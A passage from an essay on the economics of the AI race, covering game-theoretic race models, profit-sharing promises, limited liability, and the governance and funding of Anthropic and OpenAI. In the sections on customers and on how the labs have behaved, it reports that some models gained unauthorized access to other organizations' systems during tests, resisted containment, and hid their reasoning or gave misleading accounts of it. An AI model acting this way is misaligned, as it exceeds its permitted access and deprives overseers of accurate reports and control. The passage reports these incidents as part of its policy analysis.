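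| Winner earns | Loser earns | Each lab's extra loss in a disaster | Larch's best choice if Maple tests | Larch's best choice if Maple skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | None | Skip | Skip |
| $600 billion | $500 billion | None | Test | Skip |
| $550 billion | $550 billion | None | Test | Test |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $3 trillion | Test | Skip |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $13 trillion | Test | Test |

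With prizes of $600 billion and $500 billion, Larch will test if it trusts Maple to do the same, so a credible agreement between them would be enough. With the original prizes, Larch would test under such an agreement only if a disaster cost each lab more than about $2.7 trillion. It would test alone only if a disaster cost each lab more than $12.5 trillion, because Maple would probably win anyway and Larch's testing would lower the risk only from 10% to 8.2%.

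A lot also depends on how much speed matters. If skipping the tests raised Larch's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, Larch would do better to test alongside Maple, even with the $1 trillion prize. A market where the leader changes every year or two should be safer in this respect, as long as a lab that falls behind can catch up.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more general race model in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates that model and adds a promise to share profits.

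Each lab has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so

score = capability − safety

The lab with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, and a disaster leaves every lab with nothing. Otherwise, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. At e = 0 a lab doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

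When the labs know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is

safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the lead, meaning the gap in capability between the best lab and the next, is 0.1 and e is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, for an expected payoff of just under 0.1. Losing gives it 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the runner-up could win with a safety of almost 0.2, which beats the 0.15 it would get by losing. The leader therefore keeps its safety at 0.2 to avoid being overtaken.

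Averaging over all the possible leads gives the overall risk.

| Number of labs | Enmity | Maximum capability | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 45% |

These percentages show what raises or lowers the risk, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or capability on these scales. The risk rises with a bigger gap between winning and losing, and with more competitors. It also rises when the maximum capability is lower, because the labs are then closer together in capability. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no lab knows anyone's capability, including its own.

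### When sharing profits makes a race safer

Bova and colleagues let every lab promise to donate a fraction τ (tau) of the winner's profits. A second number, d, measures how much less a lab values the donation than the same money in its own hands. At d = 0 it values them equally, and at d = 1 the donated money is worthless to it. The promise reduces enmity to

new enmity = e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)

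When d = 0.2, a promise to donate half the profits lowers enmity e from 0.5 to 0.28. A leader with a lead of 0.1 then chooses a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2. With two labs and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster averaged over all leads falls from 23% to 13%. Each lab's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67, since it gains more from avoiding disasters than it loses by donating.

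If the labs promise to donate everything, winning and losing are worth the same and nobody gains by cutting safety. With these numbers, a lab gains from signing such a promise only if d is at most 0.42, meaning it values a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. Founders who already plan to give away most of their wealth might meet this condition, but an ordinary shareholder probably wouldn't. At d = 1 the formula leaves enmity unchanged, so the promise doesn't make the race any safer.

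The promise must also be credible, and it takes effect only if every competitor signs. A lab far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway would lose money by signing. The leader has much more to gain in a close race. With a lead of 0.1 and d = 0.42, it does best by promising about 87% of the profits, which raises its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.63. Bova and colleagues found more generally that labs have stronger reasons to sign when the race is more dangerous, although they advise against making it more dangerous to get labs to sign.

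The weakest assumption is that a lab can eliminate the risk by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, a smaller gap between the prizes will make labs more cautious but may not prevent them from building an unsafe model.

### Gains for shareholders, losses for outsiders

In both examples the labs suffer from a disaster, but limited liability means a company's shareholders can lose no more than their stake. If the company owes more than it has, its creditors and victims are not paid in full, and they cannot take the shareholders' other assets to cover the rest.

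Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion is considering a release with a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in harm. Shareholders can lose no more than the lab's value, so their expected net gain is $99 billion minus $15 billion, or $84 billion. Even if the victims could collect the lab's full $1.5 trillion, they would still bear $18.5 trillion in losses, or $185 billion in expectation.

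This calculation leaves out users' gains. If users expected to gain more than about $101 billion, the release would be worthwhile overall, though the victims and the users might be different people. Labs have too little reason to consider outsiders' losses, but they also have too little reason to consider outsiders' gains, because they keep only part of the value they create. Limited liability therefore doesn't prove that labs release too much. It matters most for disasters that cost far more than the lab is worth.

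Insurance could close some of the gap, because an insurer would charge more for risky releases. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus's nearly 70,000 words on risks describe these harms as possible costs to Anthropic and don't add up what they would cost everyone else. Securities law calls for this focus on the company, so it is little evidence of Anthropic's motives, but investors pricing the shares have no reason to estimate the costs to everyone else.

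### Why a valuable lab might be careful

A company with more to lose has more reason to avoid ruin. For the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion lab, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $15 billion. In March 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, the same risk would have been an expected loss of about $0.6 billion. High expected profits can therefore encourage speed while labs are still competing for them and caution once one lab has secured them. This gives an established leader more reason to be careful than a struggling challenger, and the most dangerous lab may be one that is about to run out of money.

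Customers can also punish carelessness. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its payment systems will care a lot about such incidents. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen, so commercial reputation protects customers better than it protects everyone else.

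Governments can reward or penalize caution. Nolan describes how Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is still fighting the label in court and has warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away. Its refusal is reasonable evidence that a lab will sometimes give up revenue on principle, but the dispute was about how customers use a model, not how fast the lab builds the next one.

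### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Outside shareholders therefore can't simply vote for faster releases. The duty gives directors legal protection if they choose safety over profit, but it doesn't specify how to weigh the two. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by a model can't.

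The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but cannot manage the company or set its strategy. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Four of its five seats are filled, one of them by former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote also lets them elect the remaining directors, and that issuing new shares can't dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in proportion to those of the public shareholders. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in it. Until then, according to the prospectus, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

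The trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that in early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with chief executive Dario Amodei able to break a tie. The trust agreement wasn't public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trustees look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

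So the founders' judgement matters more than the trust's. Each founder has a strong financial interest, holding about 240 million shares worth $29 billion on 3 December. They have pledged to donate four-fifths of this, which would leave each with about $5.8 billion. It is hard to believe that most people would let the last billion decide a question of human survival, but the money the founders plan to donate could also tempt them, because they can tell themselves it will do good.

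### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its non-profit foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety committee can make the company hold back a model. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On paper, this rule is stronger than Anthropic's general duty to balance interests.

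The people applying the rule are less independent, because the foundation and the company had almost the same directors when the agreement took effect. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a financial stake, worth around $290 billion. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would therefore cost it about $29 billion in future grants.

The agreement may not last either. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change it because the structure made it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI had already removed its profit caps when it needed more money.

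### Pressure that doesn't need votes

Investors without votes can still refuse to buy more shares. This gives them more influence over OpenAI because its November funding round would cover only about two months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027. Announcing that its next model would be a year late could therefore threaten the company's survival.

Anthropic has much more money to fund a delay. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, estimates that it raised about $117 billion after costs from the listing and private share sale. Together with the $131 billion it already had, that would cover more than three years of operations at the third quarter's rate, even with no revenue. But Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth far more than its cash. Some require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Anthropic warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others.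 It seems able to afford a short delay, but it might not be able to afford a long pause if it paused alone.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have several reasons to want it to grow. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Employees with shares also gain when the share price rises, and a lab that pays them in shares needs a good share price to recruit.

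Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Some investors may have wanted to hear that, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's public benefit duty could make them value the shares at a discount.

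### How the labs have behaved

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a serious dispute inside the two labs. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, these models have been hard to contain, and some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want training to stop. Employees also said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

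OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. If these statements are accurate, the labs have accepted at least some delay, but neither said how much.

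Anthropic's development has nevertheless accelerated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Amodei called on the industry to slow down while METR was at work. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

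With prizes of $600 billion and $500 billion, Larch would test if Maple did but not alone, so it would call for a slowdown while speeding up, even though that looks hypocritical. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way, since Anthropic offers to host outside evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A lab that had no intention of slowing down could make the same offer without giving anything up. Anthropic's lobbying would be a better test of its intentions, but that evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft bill from the company was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden a lot of state law.

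This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of money. People at the labs may also hurry because they want to make discoveries, beat a rival, stay ahead of China or ensure that a lab they consider responsible builds advanced AI first. A non-profit with the same beliefs might move just as fast. Expected profits also grew alongside the models' abilities, so any change in behaviour could be a response to either. Employees who speak to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and we can't tell from two dozen sources how common their view is among thousands of staff.

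Comparing similar decisions made under different pressure would give better evidence. Researchers could check whether a lab shortens its tests after a competitor's release or when it is about to raise money. Anthropic's listing offers a before-and-after comparison, but two weeks of trading is far too little to learn from. Internal records of models that a lab delayed or cancelled would help most, since outsiders seldom hear about them.

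### Policies that depend on the forecast

If one lab comes to dominate, breaking it up could lower prices and spread power, but in the race model, going from two labs to five raises the average chance of disaster from 23% to 45%. If several labs already compete closely, competition authorities could do more for safety by making clear that labs are allowed to agree on common testing periods, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of breaking antitrust law.

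Windfall taxes raise little if customers get most of the gains. If one lab earns enormous profits, a tax could also affect the race, but the two models give different results. In the example with Larch and Maple, a 50% tax on all earnings would halve the disaster loss needed to make mutual testing worthwhile, from $2.7 trillion to about $1.4 trillion. In the Armstrong model, the same tax has no effect on safety if the labs put no value on what the government does with the money, because it shrinks the payoffs from winning and losing by the same proportion. A tax that took a larger share from the winner would narrow the gap between those payoffs in both models.

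Lenders and investors could require safety tests before they release each instalment of funding. A lab that has to raise money every few months would have to meet these conditions, but it could ignore them once it can fund itself. If forecasters expect labs to become very profitable, lenders and investors would need to attach the conditions before that happens.

### Policies that make sense either way

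Disclosure and outside testing are useful whether AI ends up with one rich lab or several poor ones, because a rich lab may have the power to hide problems and a poor one may be desperate enough to do so. METR's access to Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a frontier lab in some depth, but Anthropic had to invite them. A legal right of access would cover labs that don't invite outsiders. Chakravorti proposes a "Public Risk Statement" alongside the prospectus, which would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

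Governments should be careful about which information they make public, because in the race model labs may cut safety further when they know exactly how close their rivals are. Publishing test failures and security incidents avoids most of this problem, while detailed capability results could go to a regulator in confidence. Someone also needs the power to delay a release, because otherwise a lab under pressure can see a bad test result and release anyway.

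Making labs pay for the harm they cause is sensible under any forecast, but it works differently for rich and poor labs. A lab worth $1.5 trillion can pay for a $10 billion accident, while one with $1 billion can't, so smaller developers would need compulsory insurance. Neither could pay for $20 trillion in harm, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court left to order payment. Rules for risks of that size therefore have to apply before a lab releases a model.
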